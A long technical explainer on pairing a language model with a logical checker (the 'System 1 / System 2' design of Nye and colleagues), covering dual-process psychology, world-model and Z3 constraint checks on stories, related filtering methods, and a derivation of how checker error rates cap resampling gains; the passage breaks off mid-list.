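# Pairing a language model with a logical checker: the System 1 and System 2 design and what it has shown

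## Why language models contradict themselves, and the idea of two systems

Pairing a language model with a logical checker creates a text-writing system with two parts. The language model, or proposer, writes a candidate, which may be a sentence, a plan or an answer. The checker, a separate program, compares the candidate with a small set of explicit facts and rules, then accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects it, the proposer writes another. Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) described this design in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* and tested it mainly on short stories, where the aim was to keep the characters and their relationships free of contradictions. They called the language model "System 1" and the checker "System 2", after the psychological terms for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

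### How likely text comes to contradict itself

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is therefore a product of these single steps:

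$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each factor measures how well a token fits the text before it, going by the patterns in the training data. Consistency comes in only indirectly. Human writers mostly avoid contradicting themselves, so consistent continuations tend to be the likelier ones, but a contradictory continuation keeps some probability too. Suppose that at a hundred points in a long story the model gives a 3% chance to a sentence that clashes with something earlier. If those chances are independent, the story contains at least one contradiction with probability $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. (The numbers are invented. Real rates vary a great deal with the model and the kind of text.)

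Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture*, also point out that sampling cannot take back a token once it has produced it, so a mistake becomes part of the text that shapes everything after it. Reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before they answer, partly overcome this limit because they can write a correction later, though they still only add tokens. Knowles and colleagues concede that a model could in principle do without backtracking if it made the right choices early enough and accurately enough.

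Nye and colleagues illustrate the problem with two examples that one of them, Brenden Lake, had published with Gregory Murphy in 2020. Both come from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For prompts of the form "A dolphin is a ...", the model's most likely continuation was "mammal", "fish" or "bird", depending on small differences in wording. In another text, GPT-2 gave unicorns "four horns" directly after implying that they have one. The examples are old, and they illustrate a mechanism better than they indicate how often current models contradict themselves.

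A checker would need different information to catch each of these errors. For the unicorn error, it needs only a record of the story so far. The dolphin answer may not contradict anything in its prompt, so the checker needs an outside fact, that dolphins are mammals. Neither error comes from a single faulty line in the model that an engineer could correct. Nye and colleagues give this difficulty as part of their motivation. They note that even after someone has diagnosed an error, it is unclear how to make a targeted fix, especially when retraining is impractical. They therefore left the model unchanged and put the fix outside it.

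### The bat, the ball and the slow override

The labels System 1 and System 2 come from dual-process theory in psychology. Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason were among those who developed the theory for human reasoning in the 1970s, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West later introduced the labels. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) describes System 1's operations as fast, automatic, effortless and associative, and System 2's as slower, serial, effortful and deliberately controlled. System 2 also monitors what System 1 produces, though Kahneman stresses that this monitoring is usually lax.

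Kahneman's illustration is a puzzle from the psychologist Shane Frederick. Together a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Nearly everyone feels a first impulse to say 10 cents, because $1.10 splits so naturally into a dollar and ten cents. But a ball at 10 cents means a bat at $1.10 and a total of $1.20. If the ball costs $b$, then $b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10$, which gives $b = 0.05$, or 5 cents. Frederick found that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave a wrong answer. Any of them could have done the sum that exposes the error, and Kahneman's conclusion is that they offered a response without checking it. (GPT-3, the main language model in the 2021 work, also answered 10 cents.)

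People make similar mistakes on logic puzzles. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) describes older experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, yet 71% of participants accepted it. Only 56% accepted a valid argument with the less believable conclusion that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. When later experiments put people under time pressure or made them hold other material in memory while they reasoned, logical accuracy fell and belief influenced their answers more. Evans and Stanovich take this as evidence for two processes, because if the task had only become harder, people should have guessed at random more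 often.

Theorists disagree about how the fast and slow processes interact. In the theories that Evans and Stanovich favour, which they call default-interventionist, the fast process produces a default answer and the slow process may intervene. In parallel theories, such as Steven Sloman's, both run from the start and any conflict is resolved afterwards. Nye and colleagues built on the default-interventionist view. They quote Evans on slow thinking that can "override or inhibit default responses", and in their design the language model produces the default response and the checker can override it.

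The machine version differs from human reasoning in two ways. People can skip checking their intuitive answers, and Frederick's students went wrong largely because they did. The machine runs every candidate through the checker, so skipped checks cannot cause errors. But the machine is weaker at correcting mistakes. A person who notices that 10 cents cannot be right can work out that the answer is 5 cents, whereas the 2021 checker can only reject a candidate, and a new one has to come from the proposer.

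### Rules, solvers and the term "neuro-symbolic"

The checker in this design works with symbolic rules, which are statements in a formal language with one fixed meaning. Two examples are "for every $x$, if $x$ is a dolphin then $x$ is a mammal" and "for every $x$, if $x$ is a mammal then $x$ is not a fish". A constraint solver is a program that checks whether a set of such statements can all be true together. Suppose a story has established that Flipper is a dolphin, and the proposer now generates a sentence saying that Flipper is a fish. The two rules together forbid this, though neither does alone, so the solver reports that the set is contradictory. The contradiction follows however far apart the two sentences are in the story. Nye and colleagues used Z3, a widely available solver, for their stories about families.

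A neuro-symbolic system joins a neural network, which learns patterns from data, to explicit symbols and rules of this kind. The two parts appear to resemble the two systems of psychology. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that this resemblance has led more AI researchers to reconsider how the neural and symbolic traditions relate.

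### A slow process that solves instead of vetting

Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) drew on the same psychology but proposed a different design. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, they describe a System 2 that "kicks in and solves" a problem when it is too complex for System 1. Theirs is a vision paper that lists research questions and does not present a built system. One of the questions is what should trigger the switch from fast to slow thinking.

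Largely the same group soon proposed an answer. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, outline an architecture named SOFAI, in which a fast solver always goes first and returns an answer together with a confidence level. A third component, the metacognitive module, then decides in two stages whether more thought is worth having. It adopts the fast answer at once if time or memory is short, or if the confidence is high enough for what is at stake. Otherwise it estimates the reward to expect from each solver and calls the slow one only if

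$$E[\text{reward of slow solver}] - E[\text{reward of fast answer}] > \text{expected cost of slow solver}.$$

The group did not assume that the slow solver is always better. When they published, they were still building their two test cases, one on finding paths across a grid and one on planning around what other agents know.

On the bat-and-ball question, SOFAI's slow solver, if called, would solve the equation and return 5 cents. A checker of the 2021 kind would add a 10-cent ball to a $1.10 bat, get $1.20 instead of the stated total of $1.10, reject the answer and wait for another guess, which may be no better. But if SOFAI's fast solver returned 10 cents with high confidence, the metacognitive module could accept it without a check, and people get the puzzle wrong because they too are confident in the wrong answer.

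Which arrangement is possible depends mostly on the task. Calling a slow solver works only if the solver can produce the finished answer, as programs for arithmetic and route planning can. No such program exists for fiction. A constraint solver can establish that two family relationships clash, but it cannot write the next sentence of a story. If the output has to be natural prose and only a few facts have to stay fixed, it is more practical to have the slow system check what the fast one writes.

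### The dispute within psychology

AI papers often present the two-system theory as more settled than it is. Psychologists still disagree about whether there are two systems, yet Booch and colleagues write that people use System 1 for about 95% of their decisions, and the 2022 survey attributes 98% of thinking to it.

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that the paired features used to distinguish the two systems (fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, associative and rule-based) do not reliably occur together. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts their point, a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six such pairs allow 64 combinations, but a strict two-system theory permits only two. They argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, so one kind of process can explain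 both.

Evans and Stanovich accept much of this. They agree that the features don't always occur together, but reply that most were only ever typical of the two kinds of thinking. On their account, slow thinking is defined by drawing heavily on working memory and letting a person reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from what they believe. Fast processes run on their own without working memory. They argue that the theory needs only one clear dividing property, and that describing both kinds of thinking as rule-following doesn't show whether the same mechanism carries them out. They have also dropped the labels "System 1" and "System 2", because the fast side is a collection of many systems. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary in the same journal issue, counters that their resulting model looks much like the single-process account they reject. Evans and Stanovich's defence seems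 sound as far as it goes, but it keeps the distinction by giving up most of the feature list, which is what AI writers usually borrow.

Other experiments test more directly whether sound reasoning depends on slow thinking to correct a wrong first answer. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys had people answer a reasoning problem immediately and then gave them time to reconsider. A tight deadline and a competing mental task kept slow thinking out of the first answer. If sound reasoning depends on correction, people who finish with the right answer should mostly start with the wrong one. But *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow*, which summarises this and later work, reports that in many of the trials that ended correctly, the first answer was already correct. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) challenged the same idea with seven studies of the bat-and-ball question.

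Correct final answers are uncommon in these experiments, so the results do not show that fast thinking is generally logical. Some of the apparent logic may also be shallow, since *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* suggests that people sometimes get probability problems right by reacting to a conspicuous number that happens to point to the correct answer. Even so, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews the evidence and concludes that there is "no solid ground" for attributing logical answers only to slow thinking. De Neys treats this as independent of whether the two kinds of thinking differ in nature or only in degree. De Neys had earlier joined Evans and Stanovich in signing *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), a reply to critics who wanted to drop the two-type scheme.

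### What the analogy can justify

An engineer can use a design from this literature without accepting the whole theory. Booch and colleagues call the two systems "metaphors and short-hands" and describe the parallel with machine learning and symbolic AI as "very loose". Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, treat the rival psychological theories as a catalogue of ways to connect a neural part to a symbolic one. They advise using the theories "solely as inspiration", because a psychological model has to reproduce human mistakes, which nobody wants in a machine. The dispute among psychologists also matters little to the design, since engineers can build a machine with two components whether or not people have two systems.

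The analogy with human thinking doesn't show that the design works. It also doesn't imply that a fast proposer must stay illogical. If people can have sound intuitions about the bat-and-ball problem, a better language model might be right on its first try and leave little for the checker to correct. Calling a checker "System 2" doesn't make it correct, either. Evans and Stanovich list the belief that slow thinking always yields right answers among the fallacies about their theory, and a program that applies a badly written rule will reject good sentences. The two halves of the 2021 system are also less separate than their names suggest. A constraint solver cannot process English, so Nye and colleagues had GPT-3 first translate each candidate sentence into formal statements, which puts a fast and fallible process inside the part they call System 2.

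## How the design works, step by step

The checker that Nye and colleagues built has two parts. A fact extractor turns each candidate sentence into a few formal statements. A minimal world model holds the story's current state and the rules it must obey, and checks whether the new statements fit them. The model is minimal because it tracks only the few facts its designers wanted to keep consistent, such as who is holding an object or who is whose mother, and leaves out weather, mood and plot.

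### The loop

In outline, the program does this:

```
story = opening sentences
state = facts extracted from the opening

for each new sentence:
    repeat up to BUDGET times:
        candidate = proposer(story)
        facts     = extract(candidate)
        if facts are consistent with state and rules:
            add candidate to story
            update state with facts
            go on to the next sentence
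    if no candidate passed: count an error
```

The state changes only when a sentence passes. The program deletes a rejected sentence before drawing another, so the proposer continues from the same story and the mistake cannot influence later sentences as it would in ordinary generation.

Redrawing works because the proposer samples its tokens. If it always took the most likely token, the second candidate would be identical to the first. For the family stories, Nye and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They allowed ten candidates per sentence and counted an error if the tenth still contradicted the story. The system doesn't pass the reason for a rejection back to the proposer, although some later systems for long stories do this and request a repair. Nye and colleagues kept the search simple on purpose, and suggest that beam search,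 which extends several promising texts in parallel, could improve it.

Engineers can swap the design's parts. For the simplest stories, the proposer was GPT-3 with ten example stories in its prompt. GPT-3 often returned an empty string on family stories, so the researchers switched to BART, a much smaller model that they had trained further on human-written family stories. In a third test, on following instructions in a grid, the world model was a simulator of the grid.

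### Who has the apple

The simplest stories imitate bAbI, a collection of machine-generated texts in which people walk between rooms and carry things about. In the example that Nye and colleagues use, Daniel goes to the garden, Mary travels to the office, and Daniel grabs the apple. The fact extractor turns these sentences into three commands: `go(Daniel, garden)`, `go(Mary, office)` and `pickup(Daniel, apple)`. A Python program of fewer than 200 lines carries the commands out. It creates a record for each person, place and object at the first mention, and after the third command the records amount to this:

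```
Daniel:  location = garden   inventory = [apple]
Mary:    location = office   inventory = []
apple:   location = garden   holder = Daniel
```

Each command has preconditions, which are things that must be true before it can run:

- `go` requires that the person is not already in the place. It then moves the person and everything the person carries.
- `pickup` requires that nobody holds the object. If the program has a location for the object, the person must be there too.
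- `drop` requires that the object is in the person's inventory.

If the proposer continues with "Mary dropped the apple there," the extractor produces `drop(Mary, apple)`, which clashes with the record that Daniel holds the apple. In the code that mtensor (2021) posted on GitHub, the program tries to take the apple out of Mary's inventory. Python raises an error because the apple isn't there, and the program treats that error as a rejection, without comparing Mary with Daniel.

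The `drop` function clears the apple's holder before it tries to remove the apple from the inventory, so an error during removal leaves the change half made. If the program continued from there, the apple would belong to nobody, and a later sentence could wrongly give it to someone else. A rebuilt system therefore has to restore the old state before it continues. The posted code keeps a list of past commands and has a function that empties the world, so it can replay the story from the beginning.

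If the next candidate is "Daniel went to the patio", the command passes, and the apple moves to the patio with him. Suppose Daniel later puts it down there. If a candidate then has Mary pick up the apple while she is still in the office, it will fail, even though no sentence stated that the apple was on the patio. The main reason to track a state is to catch contradictions like this, which comparing the sentences' wording would probably miss.

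The preconditions also treat gaps in the story unevenly. A person may pick up an object whose location nobody has mentioned, but may drop an object only if they acquired it earlier in the story. A story that began "Mary dropped the apple" would therefore fail at once, although a human reader would assume that she had been carrying it. This does little harm in bAbI's small world but would matter a good deal in freer prose.

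### Getting facts out of English

The Python program can process `go(Mary, office)` but not "Mary traveled to the office". Nye and colleagues used GPT-3 to convert sentences into commands, a task known as semantic parsing. They did this by few-shot prompting, which needs no further training. They put a handful of worked examples into the prompt, added the new sentence at the end, and took whatever GPT-3 wrote next as the parse. The prompt for the apple stories has a one-line instruction naming the three commands, and eight examples. Several of the examples show that different verbs can mean the same command, with "grabbed", "got" and "took" all becoming `pickup`, and "left" and "put down" both becoming `drop`.

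The family stories are harder to parse because people mention relationships in passing when they write naturally. In one example in the prompt, Jerry asks his father George for money, and the parse is "Jerry is George's child". A sentence about having a wonderful time gets the parse "None".

For these stories, the parse is a plain English sentence, which ordinary code then converts into logic. Nye and colleagues found that GPT-3 parsed more successfully into sentences like "Bob is Joe's father" than into forms like `father(Bob, Joe)`. They report no figures and do not explain the difference, but two reasons seem likely. GPT-3 learned mostly from prose, so a short English sentence is closer to what it usually produces. The formal version also relies on a convention for which name is the father's, and conventions vary. In `father(Bob, Joe)` the first person is the father, but in the group's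 own family rules `child(x, y)` means that the second person is the child. The apple commands carry less of this risk because the only sensible reading of `go(Bob, roof)` is that Bob goes to the roof.

*Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) reports that GPT-3 was substantially more accurate when its target output was English-like than when it was a formula in the style of the programming language Lisp, and that the same was true of BART and GPT-2.

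The choice of formal language also affects accuracy. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) had seven language models translate logic puzzles into four formal languages for a solver. Averaged over two sets of puzzles, the models reached about 65% accuracy with standard first-order logic and 46% with Pyke, a language of if-then rules. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Two of the four languages expressed the same logic in different notations and went to the same theorem prover, and the average gap between them across all the models was only five points. For one small DeepSeek model, however, the best score was about 70% with one and 29% with the other.

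The family checker accepts about two dozen kinship words, such as "wife", "grandson" and "mother-in-law", and maps each to one of a few basic relations. It ignores everything else. If the parse is "Mark is Mary's friend", the checker adds nothing to the state, and the sentence passes. A sentence with no family content therefore always passes, so a character could die in one line and play hide-and-seek in the next. In the apple program, by contrast, any command other than `go`, `pickup` and `drop` triggers the same kind of error as a broken precondition.

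### The family rules

Moving an apple changes only a couple of records, but a single fact about a family can imply several others. Nye and colleagues therefore wrote the family rules in logic and used the solver Z3 to draw the inferences. Of the roughly thirty rules, thirteen derive one relationship from two others, and the rest define inverses, symmetry and ancestry or rule out a few impossible cases. The rules ignore gender, so "uncle" below means an aunt or an uncle. In each formula, the second person is the relative of the first, so $\text{uncle}(x,y)$ means that $y$ is $x$'s uncle.

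| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| $\text{spouse}(x,z) \land \text{child}(z,y) \Rightarrow \text{child}(x,y)$ | A spouse's child is one's own child |
| $\text{child}(x,z) \land \text{child}(z,y) \Rightarrow \text{grandchild}(x,y)$ | A child's child is a grandchild |
| $\text{child}(x,z) \land \text{sibling}(z,y) \Rightarrow \text{child}(x,y)$ | A child's sibling is also one's child |
| $\text{spouse}(x,y) \Leftrightarrow \text{spouse}(y,x)$ | Marriage goes both ways |
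| $\text{child}(x,y) \Leftrightarrow \text{parent}(y,x)$ | Parent is the inverse of child |
| $\text{uncle}(x,y) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{parent}(x,y)$ | An uncle cannot be a parent |
| $\text{ancestor}(x,y) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{ancestor}(y,x)$ | Two people cannot be each other's ancestors |
| $\text{uncle}(x,y) \Rightarrow \exists z\,(\text{sibling}(y,z) \land \text{child}(z,x))$ | An uncle has a sibling who is the child's parent |

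One of the stories opens with Marie and her husband Robert, who like to go fishing. Marie's son Allan stays at home because he hates it. BART then proposed "Allan and his uncle Robert went to the park." Each half of that sentence is unremarkable, and the story has not yet described Robert as anyone's father. The contradiction emerges in seven steps:

1. $\text{spouse}(\text{Marie},\text{Robert})$, from the first sentence.
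2. $\text{child}(\text{Marie},\text{Allan})$, from the second sentence.
3. $\text{spouse}(\text{Robert},\text{Marie})$, from step 1, because marriage goes both ways.
4. $\text{child}(\text{Robert},\text{Allan})$, from steps 3 and 2, because a spouse's child is one's own.
5. $\text{parent}(\text{Allan},\text{Robert})$, from step 4, by the inverse rule.
6. $\text{uncle}(\text{Allan},\text{Robert})$, from the candidate.
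7. $\neg\,\text{parent}(\text{Allan},\text{Robert})$, from step 6, because an uncle cannot be a parent.

Steps 5 and 7 cannot both be true. Z3 therefore reports that the statements are unsatisfiable, meaning that no possible family fits them all, and the program discards the sentence. (Step 4 rests on an assumption that real families break. Hamlet, whose uncle married his mother, could not pass this check.)

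The replacement sentence was about Allan and his aunt Beverly going to Disney World. The story had not mentioned Beverly before, so nothing in it supports the claim that she is Allan's aunt. The sentence still passes, because Z3 only checks that at least one possible family fits all the statements, such as one in which Beverly is Marie's sister. The program then adds Beverly to the state as Allan's aunt. The test is deliberately weak, because a story could hardly add anything new if each sentence had to follow logically from the ones before it.

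Some contradictions involve more people. In another story, Tracy has a daughter, Shantel, and Shantel has a daughter, Lizzie. The rejected candidate had Lizzie playing with "her sister Tracy". Lizzie is Shantel's child, and the rules say that a sibling of someone's child is also that person's child, so Tracy would have to be Shantel's daughter. But Tracy is Shantel's mother, so each woman would be the other's ancestor. The solver finds this contradiction by combining general rules, none of them specifically about grandmothers and sisters, so a short list of rules can cover many situations that its writers never thought of.

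### The same loop at Georgia Tech

A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology independently reached nearly the same design somewhat earlier. Lara Martin defended the doctoral thesis *Neurosymbolic Automated Story Generation* on 7 December 2020, according to Georgia Tech's notice, *PhD Defense by Lara J. Martin* (2020). Martin's adviser, Mark Riedl, describes the system in *An Introduction to AI Story Generation*, a 2021 primer in The Gradient that dates the thesis to 2021. GPT-2 writes a continuation, and a parser picks out its verb. VerbNet, a large lexicon of English verbs, then supplies the verb's preconditions and effects. If the effects of earlier sentences do not support the preconditions, the program rejects the continuation. Otherwise it adds the new effects to a list of propositions about the story world.

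The idea grew out of a 2018 program by Martin, Sood and Riedl for playing tabletop games such as Dungeons and Dragons. That program generated abstract events, each with a subject, a verb, an object and a modifier, and filtered them with rules from VerbNet. A second network then turned the chosen event back into a sentence. *Using Language Models in Causal Story Generation* (Li, 2020), an undergraduate thesis from the same group, points out that the abstract events drop details such as relative location, and that many different sentences are reduced to the same event. Li therefore let GPT-2 write whole sentences and used the formal version only for the check. GPT-2 produced ten continuations at a time, the filter removed the invalid ones, and the program chose at random among the rest. For instance, a sentence in which someone kills an inanimate object would fail because "kill" requires a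 living victim.

With VerbNet, the designer doesn't have to write new rules for every kind of story, as Nye and colleagues had to. The Georgia Tech filter is also stricter than their Z3 checker. Martin's version checks whether the earlier text supports a new sentence, while the Z3 checker only checks for contradictions. Li's version discards any sentence for which the parser finds no matching pattern in VerbNet, whereas the Z3 checker would let it through. Li's parser often failed on complex sentences, so the filter probably discarded some good ones.

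### Scores, word constraints, plans and solvers

Programmers had long used a second model to choose among a language model's outputs, usually by reranking, in which the second model scores several candidates and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. This suits broad qualities such as style or relevance, which nobody can write down as rules. But a reranker always returns one of the candidates, even if all ten make Robert an uncle, whereas a filter would reject them all. For comparison, Nye and colleagues built a learned alternative to the logical checker. It used a natural language inference (NLI) model, a neural network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For questions about the apple stories, it picked the most likely of ten candidates. For the family stories, it worked as a filter, rejecting a sentence when the NLI model put the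 probability of a contradiction above 0.9.

A learned check can also look for a positive connection between sentences. *Inferring the Reader* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents CAST, a system in which GPT-2 generates new versions of each sentence until one connects with the sentence before. COMET, a neural model of common sense, predicts what the characters want, feel and are likely to do. After a sentence in which one character gives another a burger, COMET may predict that the second character wants to thank the first. If the second character says thanks in the next sentence, that sentence implies the same intention, so the two match. For a story with one character, CAST compares five such pairs of predictions and accepts the new sentence if at least three match. A pair counts as a match when a measure of similarity in meaning exceeds 80%.

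This partly addresses a problem that the apple program cannot, which is that a story can be consistent and still wander. However, CAST compares each candidate only with the sentence just before it. If Daniel picked up the apple ten sentences ago, the comparison doesn't take into account that he has it. CAST's test also rejects many candidates, so Peng and colleagues raise the probability of words related to COMET's inferences while GPT-2 is writing.

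Other systems go further in that direction and apply strict constraints word by word. One method that Nye and colleagues discuss, NeuroLogic decoding, forces a text to include or avoid given keywords. It would not help with the apple, because "Mary", "dropped" and "apple" are all acceptable words and the error is about who is holding what at that point in the story. Such constraints work best when a program can detect a violation from the first part of the output. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) describes a function that takes the formal expression written so far and returns every token that could come next without breaking the grammar. The program blocks all other tokens, so the result is certain to be well formed and no finished candidate has to be discarded for breaking the grammar.

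That technique could be more useful inside the fact extractor than as a replacement for the filter. Beiser and colleagues split translation accuracy into two factors: the share of translations that the solver can read, and the share of those that lead to the right answer. A grammar constraint can raise the first factor to 100%, but it does not control the second. For example, `drop(Daniel, apple)` is a well-formed but wrong translation of the sentence about Mary.

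*Neural Story Planning* (Ye, Cui and colleagues, 2022) reverses the order of work by planning the plot first. It starts from a given ending, such as "Sally shot John", and works backwards. GPT-J lists what must be true for the ending to happen: Sally needs a gun, the gun must be loaded, and the two must have had some reason to fight. For each condition, the model then suggests an earlier event that would bring it about, such as buying the gun at a store. That event has its own conditions, such as Sally being at the store, so she first has to walk there. This continues until the conditions run out or match facts given at the start. The program then puts the events in chronological order.

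The apple program uses preconditions to check a sentence that already exists, while a planner uses an unmet precondition to decide what should happen next. The planner therefore builds a story toward a set ending, which the apple program doesn't have. Classical planners could guarantee that every event had a cause, but only for actions whose preconditions and effects someone had written out by hand. Ye and colleagues avoid that work by taking the preconditions from GPT-J, so the causes are only as sound as the preconditions it generates.

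In the last of these related methods, described by Beiser and colleagues, a language model translates the entire problem into a formal language and a solver computes the answer, so the proposer doesn't need to give one. Systems such as Logic-LM and LINC use this method for logic puzzles. Given that each cat is a carnivore and that Fae is a cat, the solver derives that Fae is a carnivore. Nye and colleagues used their apple program in the same way when they tested it on questions. GPT-3 translated each sentence of a story and then the question "Where is the apple?", and the world model returned the location.

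A solver that computes the answer needs a much more complete translation than a filter does. If one relevant premise is missing, the solver can return no answer or a wrong one. For a filter, the extractor can reduce "Allan and his uncle Robert went to the park" to the fact that Robert is Allan's uncle. The logic omits the park, but if the sentence passes the check, the story still includes it because the program prints the proposer's own words instead of rebuilding them from the logic.

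## What can be proved about proposing and filtering

The checker's errors limit how much redrawing rejected sentences can improve a story. At any point in the story, the result depends on three probabilities. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate sentence is right, meaning that a careful reader would find it consistent with the story so far. Let $t$ be the chance that the checker accepts a right candidate, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect checker has $t = 1$ and $f = 0$.

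### The ceiling

Each draw produces a right sentence that passes with probability $a = tp$, and a wrong sentence that passes with probability $f(1-p)$. The chance that a candidate passes at all is therefore

$$s = tp + f(1-p).$$

Without a limit on draws, the system needs $1/s$ candidates on average for each one it accepts. To end with a right sentence on draw $k$, it must reject $k-1$ candidates and then accept a right one, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}a$. Adding these terms up over a sampling budget of $N$ gives the chance of success:

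$$S_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-s)^{k-1}a = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that anything passes within the budget. The fraction $a/s$ is the precision, the share of accepted sentences that are right. A bigger budget brings the bracket closer to 1 but does not change $a/s$, so the chance of success can never exceed $a/s$. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that draws all $N$ candidates first and then picks at random among those that passed. The proof puts the candidates in a random order, so picking at random among the accepted ones is equivalent to taking the earliest.

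Suppose that $p = 0.7$, $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.2$. These numbers are invented and don't come from the rejection rates that Nye and colleagues observed. Then $a = 0.665$ and $s = 0.725$, so the system draws about 1.4 candidates per accepted sentence. The probability of success is 0.665 with one draw, 0.85 with two and 0.90 with three, and the ceiling is 0.917. With only one draw, the system does worse than the proposer alone, which would be right 70% of the time. Iyengar found this effect in real data on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. When a coding agent had only one attempt at each problem, filtering its answers through a language-model checker cut the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct answers.

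The ceiling of 0.917 applies to one sentence, and a story has many. If each of ten sentences independently reaches that ceiling, all ten are right with probability $0.917^{10}$, or about 42%. With the proposer alone, the probability is about 3%. The table shows how the result changes with the checker, keeping $p$ at 0.7.

| Checker | Draws per accepted sentence | Ceiling | Ten sentences all right |
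|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.70 | 3% |
| $t = 0.95$, $f = 0.2$ | 1.4 | 0.917 | 42% |
| $t = 0.475$, $f = 0.2$ | 2.5 | 0.847 | 19% |
| $t = 0.95$, $f = 0.05$ | 1.5 | 0.978 | 80% |
| $t = 0.475$, $f = 0$ | 3.0 | 1 | 100% |

False rejections and false acceptances do different damage. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which studies checkers for step-by-step reasoning, ties false rejections to needless "I don't know" answers and false acceptances to wrong ones. That is exact when $f = 0$, as in the bottom row, where a checker that refuses half of all good sentences costs only extra draws. Once $f$ is above zero, false rejections also lower the ceiling, because they give wrong candidates more chances to get through. Written as odds, the ceiling is

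$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f},$$

so what counts is the ratio of the two acceptance rates.

The derivation assumes that the draws are independent and share the same $p$, $t$ and $f$. This assumption holds for the 2021 loop at a given point in a story, since every redraw starts from the same text. It fails for systems that tell the proposer what was wrong. The step from one sentence to ten is weaker because once the checker accepts a wrong sentence, it adds the error to its state and may then reject correct sentences later.

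### What a checker cannot supply

If the proposer never writes a right candidate, then $p = 0$ and the chance of success is zero whatever the budget. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, account for this limit by defining the task as producing a text that satisfies the constraint and that the model has some chance of producing. When $p = 0$ and $f = 0$, the system uses up its budget and reports a failure. With $f = 0.2$ and ten draws, it accepts a wrong candidate 89% of the time, so a larger budget mostly replaces reported failures with undetected errors.

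Current coding systems still run into this limit. Iyengar looked at 175 systems whose developers had submitted results on SWE-bench Verified and found 26 of the 500 problems that none of them had solved. Even where $p$ is not quite zero, an average can hide how much it varies between problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves a problem from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80.

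The other limit is that a checker's guarantee covers only its formal specification. A sound checker never accepts a candidate that violates that specification. If a story's opening facts are consistent with the rules, and each accepted sentence leaves the recorded facts consistent, then by induction they are still consistent at the end, however long the story is and however bad the proposer is. But the proof covers only the recorded facts, while a reader judges the sentences. If the fact extractor misses the word "uncle", or if a rule is missing or wrong, a sound solver will pass a sentence that contradicts the story. The ceiling is set by $f$ measured against a reader's judgement, which can be large even though $f$ measured against the specification is zero.

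### Unit tests as checkers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for computer code using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Extended versions of both collections add many more tests. The researchers used the standard tests as the checker and the extended tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task and model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model called CodeGen-6B wrote code that also rounded every number down to an integer. The code passed the standard tests because they contained only integers.

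The less capable the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. A weaker model's accuracy can therefore have a ceiling below what a stronger model achieves in a single attempt, however many draws the weaker model gets. Several models had ceilings below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest in the study. The models are now old, so the particular gaps are a poor guide to today's models, but the argument depends only on the ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues contrast unit tests with proof checkers for mathematics, which never accept a wrong proof, so extra draws can only help.

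They also found that accepted answers got worse as the number of draws rose. This is odd at first sight, since each draw on a given task has the same odds as the one before. The explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Easy ones leave the pool after a draw or two, and the later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. A simple model in the paper's appendix has two types of task, with values that the researchers estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The checker accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. From these values, one can work out the precision of a program that passes at each draw:

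- On the first draw, 84% of the programs that pass are right.
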